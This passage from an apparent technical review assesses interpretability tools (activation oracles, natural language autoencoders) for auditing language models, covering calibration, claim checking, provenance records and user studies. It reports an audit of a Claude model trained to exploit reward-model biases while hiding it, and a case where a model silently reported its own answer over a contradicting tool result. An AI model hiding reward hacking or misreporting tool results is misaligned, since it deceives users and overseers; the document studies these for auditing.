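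Torrielli and colleagues attribute the high numbers to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. The results for the five labels support this. "Very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample, but its exact probability still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The oracles therefore had some information about their own uncertainty that the written number didn't convey.

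Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary. For Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75, although accuracy hardly changed. A caption like "18 of 20 samples agree" should therefore include the temperature. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, and that ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

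*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) used agreement as a filter on the same kind of task. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. Keeping only answers with at least 80% agreement over ten samples raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and would leave roughly 280 items unanswered that a single sample would have got right. That may be a good trade for a timeline, as long as it marks the missing answers as withheld.

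If the verbalizer always makes the same error, repeated samples will agree perfectly. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had a separation of 0.83. Twenty samples would probably have agreed on "No" nearly every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle can give the correct word some probability, or write a closely related word, without ever writing the correct word itself.

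### When a list of candidates works better

Scoring a list of candidates avoids part of this problem. The method forces each of the 20 words as the answer, measures its probability, and divides that by the total for all 20. This raised accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubled it for two. Among the more confident half of each oracle's answers, at least 90% were correct.

The gain comes from removing generic words. When the oracles wrote freely, between 98% and 100% of their wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates. These answers were words like "secret" or "password", or were blank. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 60%, "blue" 6%, "gold" 2% and the other 18 candidates 2% in total. Its free answer will usually be "secret". When only the 20 candidates are compared, "blue" gets 6/10, or 60%, and becomes the answer.

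If the real word in this example were "river" and the list didn't include it, the panel would still show "blue, 60%". Scoring candidates therefore works best when the list is complete, as in a multiple-choice question. A set of plausible languages can also work if it includes "none of these", but someone would have to test how well the oracle uses that option. The method can't discover a possibility that nobody listed. Torrielli and colleagues consider the search for an unknown objective the most important case for auditors, and the hardest. For that search, they suggest using agreement or the answer's probability to decide which answers to check by hand first.

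The confidence scores may not transfer from secret words to open-ended text. A guess at a secret word is either right or wrong, but an explanation may contain six claims whose wording varies from sample to sample, so another model has to decide which claims match. Wrong answers on the secret-word task were also mostly generic words that nobody would mistake for a secret, whereas a likely error in open-ended text is a plausible detail, such as the title of the Joseon annals, which the verbalizer could easily repeat in most samples.

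Vague answers are also a problem because they agree easily. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for specifics. It also warns that an oracle can succeed by paraphrasing the text near the activation. The secret-word task rules this out because the word never appears in the text, but it remains possible with an ordinary transcript.

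Calibration may not transfer between secret words. On Qwen3-8B, one standard correction reduced the calibration error of the agreement scores from 0.07 to 0.02 when Torrielli and colleagues fitted and tested it on random halves of the samples. When they fitted it on ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.09. All four oracles share a training recipe, and the study didn't include NLAs. Until somebody repeats the study on open-ended claims, a timeline should show "in 15 of 20 samples" rather than "75% confidence".

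### Deleting a claim and reconstructing

For NLAs, the reconstructor can also be used to check a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated false one. The pattern was noisy on individual transcripts, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

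Deletion probably takes less computation than repeated sampling. For a 500-token explanation with six claims, the reconstructor processes at most 3,500 tokens, while twenty new explanations would require the verbalizer to generate 10,000. Deletion can't be used with activation oracles, which have no reconstructor.

Denamganaï's measurements help explain why the signal is weak. When an edit replaced a single word, the reconstruction moved by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error of about 22 degrees, so the error barely grew. In 5% of the paraphrases that a judge had accepted as keeping the meaning, the reconstruction moved much further, by more than a quarter of the angle between two different conversations. A change in the reconstruction after a claim is deleted may therefore come from the altered wording rather than the missing claim.

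As in Dingeto's audit, the size of the change in error doesn't show whether a claim is true. An accurate label for the result would be "the reconstruction depends on this claim", but most readers would find that hard to use. The check is more helpful to researchers comparing groups of claims.

### Changing the prompt

Testing a claim about causes requires an experiment, and the simplest is to change the prompt and run the model again. In the language-switching case, replacing "vodka" with "champagne" showed that "vodka" wasn't needed for the Russian reply. In their hint test, Bazzani and Mossing ran each question five times with the misleading hint and five times without it, and dropped questions where fewer than four of the five answers matched. The same procedure could test a claim such as "the model chose B because B was marked".

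Accepting such a claim without the experiment would be risky. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

Changing the prompt also changes everything the model computes from it, so the experiment can show that "vodka" wasn't necessary, but not what the activation at a particular token represented. Researchers have to change the activation itself to find that out.

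### Editing an explanation to change the model

With an NLA, researchers can edit the explanation and convert the edit into a change to the activation. The reconstructor R processes the original explanation z and the edited version z′, and the difference between its outputs gives a direction:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's real activation, and α sets the size of the change relative to h. The model then continues from the new activation.

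Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot. At the end of the first line, the explanation indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then applied the resulting direction at that one token. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

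The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed edit is weak evidence against a claim because the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens.

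The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the model more likely to write that word. In a better experiment that avoids this problem, the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations for the last character of the formula's closing tag to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. They averaged the directions from five explanations and repeated the procedure ten times.

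The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change to the activation. Every answer was still a number. The researchers chart the rates for different values of α but don't give an overall success rate. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it didn't simply promote the new answer. This makes the result stronger evidence than the rabbit experiment that the explanation captured something the model used. A random direction is a fairly weak control, though, and an edit of similar size to an unrelated claim would be a better one.

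The share of even answers depended heavily on the size of the reward in the formula, and the behaviour didn't replicate on Anthropic's public interface. A panel that cites an experiment like this should give the model version and sampling settings along with the result.

Edits of this kind test only the content they change. The explanation of the couplet also contained the invented line about a white jacket, which the researchers didn't change. The mouse endings therefore support only the claim about the rhyme.

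### The misreported tool result

Sometimes a different interpretability method can check a claim. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user and told the model to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

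The NLA explanations suggested that the model computed 491 before calling the tool and later used this stored answer instead of the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When writing its final answer, the model attended to both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to the stored answer. The graph therefore supports the explanations, except that the model did not completely ignore the tool's result.

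Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model reported 491 instead of the tool's result. Because no earlier explanations mentioned it, the researchers sensibly concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and not planning to deceive, though a short-lived intention to deceive could produce the same pattern. The graph is evidence of where 491 came from, but not of why the model didn't mention the tool's answer.

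### Fallible explanations in an audit

Explanations that are often wrong can still suggest the right hypothesis. The best evidence is the auditing test on the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, which had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, AI agents with an NLA identified this as the root cause of the model's behavior 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

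In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply, and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The agent needed only one good lead among many explanations, and it could follow up by questioning the model further. If ten agents worked independently, each with a 13% chance of success, at least one would find the cause about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

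The test has several limits. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but probably favoured agents with tools that produce such evidence. Two researchers calibrated the grader by grading 22 reports by hand and adjusting the rubric until its results matched their judgements. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It also didn't help when agents could search only the early training data, because a simple search found the fictitious study there almost immediately. Text from an NLA at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

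A success rate of 12–15% is a large improvement on 3%, but most investigations with an NLA still failed. These results justify using explanations to decide what to investigate, but not presenting an explanation's account of a model's motives as a finding.

### A panel that marks each claim

A panel can show this with three marks. "Checked" means the text or the model's output settles the claim, and the mark shows whether it is true or false. "Supported" means evidence from outside the NLA's text, such as an attribution graph or a successful intervention, favours the claim without settling it. "Unchecked" covers everything else.

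Under these rules, recurrence and agreement don't qualify a claim as "supported", because both rely on the same verbalizer and can repeat its errors. The panel shows them as counts to help readers decide what to investigate next. The table applies the rules to an invented explanation of the token where Opus 4.6 reported 491. The counts are also invented, but the transcript and graph evidence is real.

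| Claim in the explanation | Mark | Evidence that the reader can open |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a calculation with a code tool | Checked: true | The sentence in the user's message |
| The tool returned 429 | Checked: false | The tool's output, which was 492 |
| The model worked out 491 before it called the tool | Supported | Attribution graph: features for "ends with 91" on the original problem |
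| The model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's | Supported | Attribution graph: stronger attention to the stored answer |
| The user is a student | Unchecked | In 18 of 20 samples (temperature 1.0); not in the transcript |
| The model wants to deceive the user | Unchecked | At 1 of the last 10 tokens; no experiment |

The panel should keep the false claim on the screen. Removing it would make the explanation look more reliable than it was, and readers wouldn't know that the verbalizer had got a number wrong. The panel also shouldn't combine the marks into one score. Three of the six claims are true or have support, but "50% verified" would hide that the most serious claim has no evidence beyond the verbalizer's own text.

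The verbalizer may write "student" for almost any arithmetic problem, so eighteen matching samples don't by themselves establish the claim about the student. An easy check would be to run the verbalizer on a few similar problems from users who aren't students. The claim about deception is harder to test. A researcher could edit "wants to deceive the user" out of the explanation, apply the change to the activation, and see whether the model begins to mention the tool's answer. If it did, the claim could move to "supported"; otherwise it would stay unchecked, with a note that the experiment had found no effect.

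## Provenance: what to record about each reading and explanation

A count such as "18 of 20 samples" is useful only if readers can find out how it was obtained. *PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard (Moreau and Missier, 2013), defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data. For a timeline, this record should show how a reading or explanation was produced and allow someone else to reproduce it.

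An explanation can have a complete provenance record and still be useless. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* documents an automatic method for labelling features. It gives the author, the settings and a link to the exact version of the code, followed by recent labels and the model that wrote each one. One label is several hundred words of the explainer model's reasoning, which repeats the instructions to be concise and breaks off at "Let's reconsider". Another is the single letter "M", for a feature whose sample text is about monogamy.

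The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has a public model card (a document describing the model), yet about three quarters of the NLA's claims were false when Dingeto checked them.

An explanation may be true even if there is no record of which tool and version produced it, but readers can't connect it to any test of fidelity, because a fidelity score applies to only one version of one tool.

### The fields

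| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the model under study, with any fine-tuning or compression |
| Text | Full prompt and conversation, who wrote each part, and any edits |
| Token position | The token and its number, or the whole span if the tool averages several |
| Layer | The layer read, the layer the tool was made for, and the reason for the choice |
| Tool | Method and exact checkpoint (saved version) of the direction, lens, autoencoder or verbalizer |
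| Tool's training data | The texts and the model version used to fit it |
| Instructions | The prompt given to the verbalizer, or the question put to an oracle |
| Sampling | Temperature, number of samples and random seed |
| Explainer and grader | Exact versions of any models that wrote labels or judged claims |
| Date and person | When the tool ran and who ran it |
| Human changes | Selection, cuts and added emphasis |

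Some fields don't apply to every cell. For example, a direction score has no sampling temperature. A blank could mean "not applicable", "withheld" or "not recorded", so the record should distinguish between them.

Reproducing a direction score means getting the same number, apart from rounding. An explanation sampled at a temperature of 1 will usually come out differently each time, so a reproduction should instead match how often a claim appears. If a claim appears in 30% of a verbalizer's explanations, it will usually appear in 2 to 10 of 20 samples. The number of samples drawn also matters when a display shows only one. A claim with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20, so someone who wants to display that claim can probably find a sample that contains it.

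### The layer that surfaced the hidden concept

The best case for recording the layer comes from the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, which had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe, and used NLAs to explain its activation at the start of each reply. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

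Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model and publish both under the caption "NLA explanation". The researchers also used a depth of two thirds for their main comparison of Claude NLAs, so their usual choice would have missed the concept. They used the earlier layer because previous research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that lead, so the record should include why the auditor chose the layer.

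The NLA checkpoint matters too. Mentions of reward models generally became more common as the NLA trained, but they spiked about halfway through, and the researchers don't know why. A count taken at the spike could differ a lot from one taken shortly before or after.

A tool may read a different layer from the one it was made for. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on models that were hiding a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. Their improved NLA takes in 28 layers at once, along with a weighted mix of activations from earlier tokens. Recording "layer 24" for this version would describe only the activation that its reconstructor tries to rebuild.

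Averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens reduces the computation needed to cover a long transcript. In tests, wider windows made secret words harder to recover. They also made invented results easier to notice, but only until the window became longer than the invented passage. If a timeline attached an explanation of a whole window to a single token, readers would look for its cause in the wrong place.

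### Results that depend on the exact version

In one experiment, a formula rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers. The result didn't replicate on the public interface, which shows how fragile a displayed result can be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the sampling settings, and report that the model's choice could also change with the numerics of the computation. The prompt printed in their paper multiplies the reward by 0.2, but a remark in the appendix gives the multiplier as 1. The result depends heavily on this number, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which value is right.

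Compressing a model also changes the numbers it computes. Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8* is a copy of the Gemma verbalizer that stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers. The suggested launch command also compresses the model under study to 8 bits and the reconstructor to 4 bits. In *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, kitft reports an average FVE of 0.763 for the original verbalizer. The compressed models may do almost as well, but someone would have to measure that. The public demonstration doesn't show which version a visitor is using.

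The verbalizer may also come from a different version of the model than the one under study. Claude NLAs typically start from a snapshot taken early in a model's fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these NLAs also seem to work on the original pretrained model and its other variants, though they didn't study this carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that auditors are likely to receive fine-tuned copies, and that training a new verbalizer for each would cost more than the audit. Reusing an existing verbalizer is reasonable, as long as the record names both versions.

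A company can retire or replace an explainer model that runs on its servers. Google Cloud lists retirement dates for its Gemini models and warns that requests to a retired one typically return an error. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for gemini-2.5-flash have instead gone automatically to gemini-3.5-flash-lite since December 1, 2026. The newer model ignores any custom temperature, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Someone who reran an old labelling script could therefore get a different model at a different temperature without seeing an error.

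In their blog post, Lin and Chanin describe one feature label as generated with "Gemini Flash 2.5", while Neuronpedia's page for another feature of the same Gemma model lists gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The method can still run as before if Lin and Chanin meant Flash-Lite, but not if they meant gemini-2.5-flash. The record should include both the model version the script requested and the version the server reports in its response, if it reports one.

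### Selection, cuts and emphasis

People can change what an explanation seems to show by excerpting or highlighting it, even if they don't reword it. In the interactive viewers of the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose both with short notes where readers need them. They label the text "Excerpted NLA explanation" and mark their highlighting "Emphasis ours". A button links each sample to the full section.

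The Claude verbalizers write bold headings themselves, so without the note about emphasis, readers might attribute the researchers' highlighting to the verbalizer, or even to Claude.

Neither note shows how much the researchers left out. An excerpt could be one sentence from the only explanation they generated, or the best sentence from fifty explanations. A better note would be "2 of 5 paragraphs, from 1 of 12 explanations", with a link to the rest. The full explanation of the rabbit couplet includes the white jacket, which the verbalizer invented, but a reader who saw only the lines about rhyming would have no reason to suspect that it had invented anything.

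The record should also note any cuts to the input. In the case of the misreported tool result, the researchers summarise the relevant part of the system prompt and disclose that they redacted the prompt itself, so outsiders know they can't repeat the test exactly.

In Neuronpedia's NLA demonstration, visitors can edit the assistant's message before requesting an explanation. In one example, Lin and Chanin change the model's answer from "cat" to "dog" and then explain the "dog" token. This is a good way to explore a model, but a screenshot could make it look as if the model had written "dog". A label such as "edited by user" beside the changed word would prevent this.

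### What Neuronpedia's pages record

Neuronpedia records more about its feature labels than most displays do. It prints the labelling method and the explainer model under each label. The page for a feature labelled "the concept of drift" also names the sparse autoencoder and the source of its sample texts, 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each.

These details can explain why labels disagree. On Neuronpedia, one feature of Gemma-3-12B is labeled "on" by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while a longer label from o4-mini, which used a different method, describes words that introduce instructions or information. The record alone can't show which label is more accurate, but the longer one seems closer because the output words that the feature promotes most include "guides" and the Chinese and Japanese words for "details" and "guide".

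The method used to explain a feature can matter more than the model that writes the explanation. Neuronpedia describes a feature that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" under an older method. A newer method also shows the explainer model the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. For this feature, those tokens were all "8", and the label became "say 8".

The level of detail varies between pages. For a feature of Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia lists the autoencoder's training dataset, its architecture, the numerical format and the exact point in the network where it reads activations. The corresponding space on the "drift" page contains only "No Configuration Found". The dataset listed on that page is the source of the sample texts, though readers could easily mistake it for the autoencoder's training data. Some labels list a dated version of the explainer, such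 as Neuronpedia's "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", while others list only a general name. None of these pages gives the label's creation date.

A later version of Neuronpedia's feature page improves on the earlier one by showing "No Scores" beside labels that nobody has scored. But the code for embedding a feature in another website has options for the explanation, plots and activations, but not for the configuration. Readers of that site would have to follow the link back to Neuronpedia to find the configuration.

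The NLA demonstration on Neuronpedia shows the model, the layer and the standing warning, but not the checkpoint, sampling settings or date. Neuronpedia's API identifies the source, for example as "kitft-l41", so adding that name to the page should be easy.

### Standards that could carry the record

PROV-DM describes provenance in terms of entities (things), activities (processes) and agents (people or software responsible for them). For an NLA explanation, the transcript, the activation and the explanation are entities, and running the verbalizer is an activity. The agents are the verbalizer, which is software, and the researcher who ran it. The fixed prompt is a "plan", the standard's term for a set of intended steps. An edited transcript would be a new entity derived from the original, so the edited "dog" transcript would stay linked to the original "cat" transcript.

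The standard also separates using something from deriving something from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting is not derived from it. Similarly, a verbalizer uses an activation and generates an explanation, but the white jacket in the explanation may not come from the activation. A careful record would state that the verbalizer used the activation, and would mark a claim as "derived from" the activation only when there was separate evidence of the derivation.

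PROV-DM is meant for any subject, so it has no fields for layers or sampling temperatures. Toolmakers would have to agree on names for those fields themselves.

Model cards already contain much of what a timeline should record about a tool. The card for the Qwen verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (kitft), lists the base model, the layer, the matching reconstructor, the two training datasets and an average FVE of 0.752, measured on the training set. It doesn't give the accuracy of the verbalizer's claims, which would be more useful to readers, or say how long the NLA trained. *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA* (ceselder) does identify its checkpoint as training step 500. This NLA also adds the activation at the verbalizer's first layer instead of replacing a token's embedding with it, so "NLA" alone is too vague as the name of a method.

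A card describes a tool, not a particular explanation, so a timeline should link to an exact revision of the card and keep its own record of the text, token, samples and cuts.

### Whether labels help readers

Most research on provenance labels concerns simple notices that AI was involved, and much of it is discouraging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar drop in perceived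 accuracy but limited other effects.

Trusting every claim less might reduce readers' over-trust in a tool whose claims are mostly false, but it wouldn't help them tell its true claims from its false ones. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested whether a graded provenance indicator would help. Readers who saw it distinguished true from false content better than those who saw a plain AI label or no label. One participant described the plain label as "a warning vs being informative".

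Leaving some items unlabelled is also risky, because people often treat content without a warning as verified, according to evidence cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, viewers couldn't reliably tell AI-generated faces from real ones, so they would have had little chance of noticing a wrong label. A timeline should therefore label computed readings as well as generated text, and software should fill in the labels when it produces the results.

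These experiments used news, faces and other everyday content. They are good evidence against relying on a bare "AI-generated" badge, but they don't show how many people would open a detailed record or understand a field such as "layer 20".

### A worked record

The record below is for an invented explanation of the spider prompt. The tool details come from kitft's model card, the verbalizer's instructions and temperature follow Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the remaining values are invented. The token number assumes one token per word.

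| Where it appears | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | Type | Text written by a second model; claims not checked |
| | Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| | Position | "webs", layer 20 |
| | Human changes | 1 of 5 samples, chosen by a person; shortened; emphasis added |
| On a click | Text | "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is"; typed by the user; not edited |
| | Exact position | Token 10 of 11; one activation, not an average |
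| | Reason for layer | The only layer this verbalizer was made for |
| | Verbalizer | nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av, not compressed |
| | Reconstructor | nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-ar, not compressed |
| | Tool's training data | WildChat-1M and Ultra-FineWeb, half each |
| | Length of training | Not recorded on the model card |
| | Instructions | The verbalizer's fixed prompt, in full |
| | Sampling | Temperature 1.0; 5 samples; seeds 1 to 5 |
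| | Selection | Sample 3, chosen because it mentions a spider; 2 of the 5 do |
| | Reconstruction | Tool's average FVE: 0.752 on its training set; this explanation: not measured |
| | Explainer and grader | Not applicable |
| | Date and person | December 4, 2026; A. Researcher |
| Exported with a screenshot | Caption | The four visible fields, printed inside the image, with a link to this record |
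| | Data file | Every field above, all 5 explanations in full, and the activation |
| | Exact versions | Revision codes for the three models and the software |

The fields most likely to change how a reader interprets an explanation belong beside it on the screen. "1 of 5 samples, chosen by a person" is one of them, because without it the explanation would look like the tool's only answer. The training data can appear after a click, since few readers could use it to judge an explanation.

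The caption has to be part of the image, because people often share screenshots without the page around them. Including the activation would add only about 7 kilobytes for this Qwen model (3,584 numbers at 16 bits each), and it would let another researcher rerun the verbalizer without running Qwen. They would still need Qwen and the prompt to confirm that the activation came from the stated text.

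If a real conversation is too private to export, the text field should read "withheld", and the file can contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Someone with permission to see the conversation could then use the hash to confirm that it is the right one.

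## User studies of displays of internal state

Fidelity scores and provenance records are of little use if people ignore or misread them. Only a few experiments have tested displays of activations with users, and the largest used direction scores rather than generated explanations.

TalkTuner (2024), one of the earliest displays studied with users, showed people a chatbot's internal representation of them. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to estimate demographics such as age, and let people change the representation as well as view it. According to Karny and colleagues, TalkTuner improved self-reported transparency and user experience.

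Users can check a display like this against what they know about themselves. A 60-year-old who sees "teenager" knows that something is wrong, although the fault could lie with the model or with the probe. If the user corrects the setting and the replies change, that is some evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Users of a display that describes the chatbot have no such knowledge to check it against.

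### Higher trust in the same chatbots

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting, everyone predicted the chatbot's score on eight traits, each scored from 0 to 10 between two poles, such as sycophantic and honest. Then 42 of them had to open a sunburst chart of scores that the researchers' software had computed from their prompt. The others saw a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt.

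The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 poles. The comparison omits a sixteenth pole, toxic, because no chatbot scored as toxic. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. They made these predictions before anyone saw the display, so the result suggests a need for such a tool but does not show that the tool works.

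Eleven also overstates the number of separate errors, because some of the traits are opposites. Someone who expects too much humour, for example, will usually expect too little seriousness. The same goes for honest and sycophantic, and for casual and formal. If each pair is counted as one trait, the eleven errors cover all eight traits.

Some of the errors may come from the scales. A rating of 9 out of 10 for empathy becomes (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8, so if the prompt's score is 0.5, the person has overestimated by 0.3, though "9" may only have meant "very empathetic". Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion may have made predictions look too extreme. They also found that shorter prompts got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so someone who wrote a long, careful prompt could appear to have overestimated its effect. Neither problem explains why people underestimated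 sycophancy, but the sycophancy score was only moderately reliable in this study (R² about 0.56, versus 0.90 or more in the follow-up).

People did judge the relative strength of traits reasonably well. Their empathy predictions correlated with the scores at 0.68, and the correlations for all 15 poles were positive.

After the chat, people who had used the display trusted their chatbot more, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042), a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the display group had already been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting before seeing the display, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. Karny and colleagues also compared the groups on six other changes or final ratings and found no significant difference. If the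 display had no effect, at least one of seven independent comparisons would still come out significant about 30% of the time.

The display had no measurable effect on what people did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with it and 1.58 without it, and their final chatbots had similar scores. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Even so, they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to use it again 6.05.

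If the rise in trust is real, it isn't clearly a benefit. The two groups had made similar chatbots, so chatbot quality doesn't explain the display group's higher trust. The extra trust could still be justified if people had learned something reassuring from the display, but then trust should have risen among those who saw good scores and fallen among those who saw bad ones. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the display that both were low priorities for the chatbot, and then received false information. A useful display should lower that person's trust, and the group's average can't show whether it did.

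Karny and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They think people trusted the system because they could see evidence of how a prompt affects the model's activations, and that this supports informed consent even if it gives them no more control. But people might respond the same way to any scientific-looking chart. In an interview that MIT published, Pataranutaporn compares the display to "something like a brain scan for AI", which could make a rough score sound like a medical test. Pataranutaporn also concludes from the study that "transparency alone is not enough".

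The lack of revisions may only mean that people had nothing to fix, since most were happy with their chatbot (5.97 out of 7 without the display and 6.21 with it). A harder task, such as repairing a prompt that makes a chatbot sycophantic, would be a fairer test.

### The 2026 follow-up

The follow-up tested whether a display helps people judge a chatbot over a whole conversation. Karny and colleagues assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a static sunburst computed from the system prompt, and 80 to the full display, whose sunburst and drift panel updated after every message. The study used two chatbots, a helpful assistant and a bold character willing to role-play.

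Each person took part in two sessions, one with each chatbot. In each session, they read the system prompt, predicted six traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody had a display in the first session, which provided a baseline for each person. The main comparisons are between groups in the second session, so practice can't explain the differences.

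To measure error, the researchers divided the ratings by 10 and compared them with the model's direction scores:

error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

The sum is over the six traits. Someone who is 0.5 away from the score on every trait has an error of 0.5. For the main outcome, the score is the average over all turns of that person's conversation. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, where a negative value means a smaller error.

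| Rating | Scores it is compared with | Any display against none | Updating against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt | −0.49 | Both groups saw the same sunburst |
| After the chat | From the system prompt | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | From the last turn | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | −0.36 | −0.32 |

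The effect was largest for the rating people made while viewing the relevant scores. Karny and colleagues treat this rating mainly as a comprehension check. For the main outcome, the two effects together imply that the static display reduced error by roughly 0.2 standard deviations and the updating display by roughly 0.5. The benefit was concentrated in conversations with the role-play character, whose scores varied more.

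These effects are modest. The averages and test statistics from the first session imply a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an effect size of −0.36 is a reduction in error of about 0.06, or 0.6 points on the scale from −10 to +10. Without a display, the typical error was between 6 and 7 points. The paper also reports an average error of 0.33 (3.3 points) for the two display groups, but this would be a far larger improvement and is hard to reconcile with the effect sizes. It is also well below the error of 0.53 (5.3 points) for the person the researchers picked as a low-error example from the static group.

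People with the updating display said they checked it more often than the static group did (d = 0.68) and relied on it more when rating the chatbot (d = 0.46). They found it more innovative but less clear.

In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the control group grew more confident without becoming more accurate. Their ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points out of 7 (p = 0.046), and their trust rose by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Neither rose significantly in the display groups. Karny et al. first wrote that transparency "reduced overconfidence", but changed this to the more cautious "helping temper overconfidence" in the latest version.

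Even this may be too strong, because a significant rise in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct comparison of the changes. The display may also have made people less sure of themselves by contradicting their impressions, which would help them only if the display was right. The trust result also seems inconsistent with the 2025 study, in which people with the display ended up trusting the chatbot more.

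### When the display is the answer key

A more basic problem with the error measure is that its reference value is the score the display shows. Suppose the display gives a chatbot an empathy score of −0.4, but independent judges who read the replies rate its empathy at +0.6. A user who copies the display has an error of 0 on this trait, while one who reads the replies and agrees with the judges has an error of 1.0. The second user would have a total error of 0.41 even with no error on the other five traits.

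The table adds a second conversation, in which the display is nearly right.

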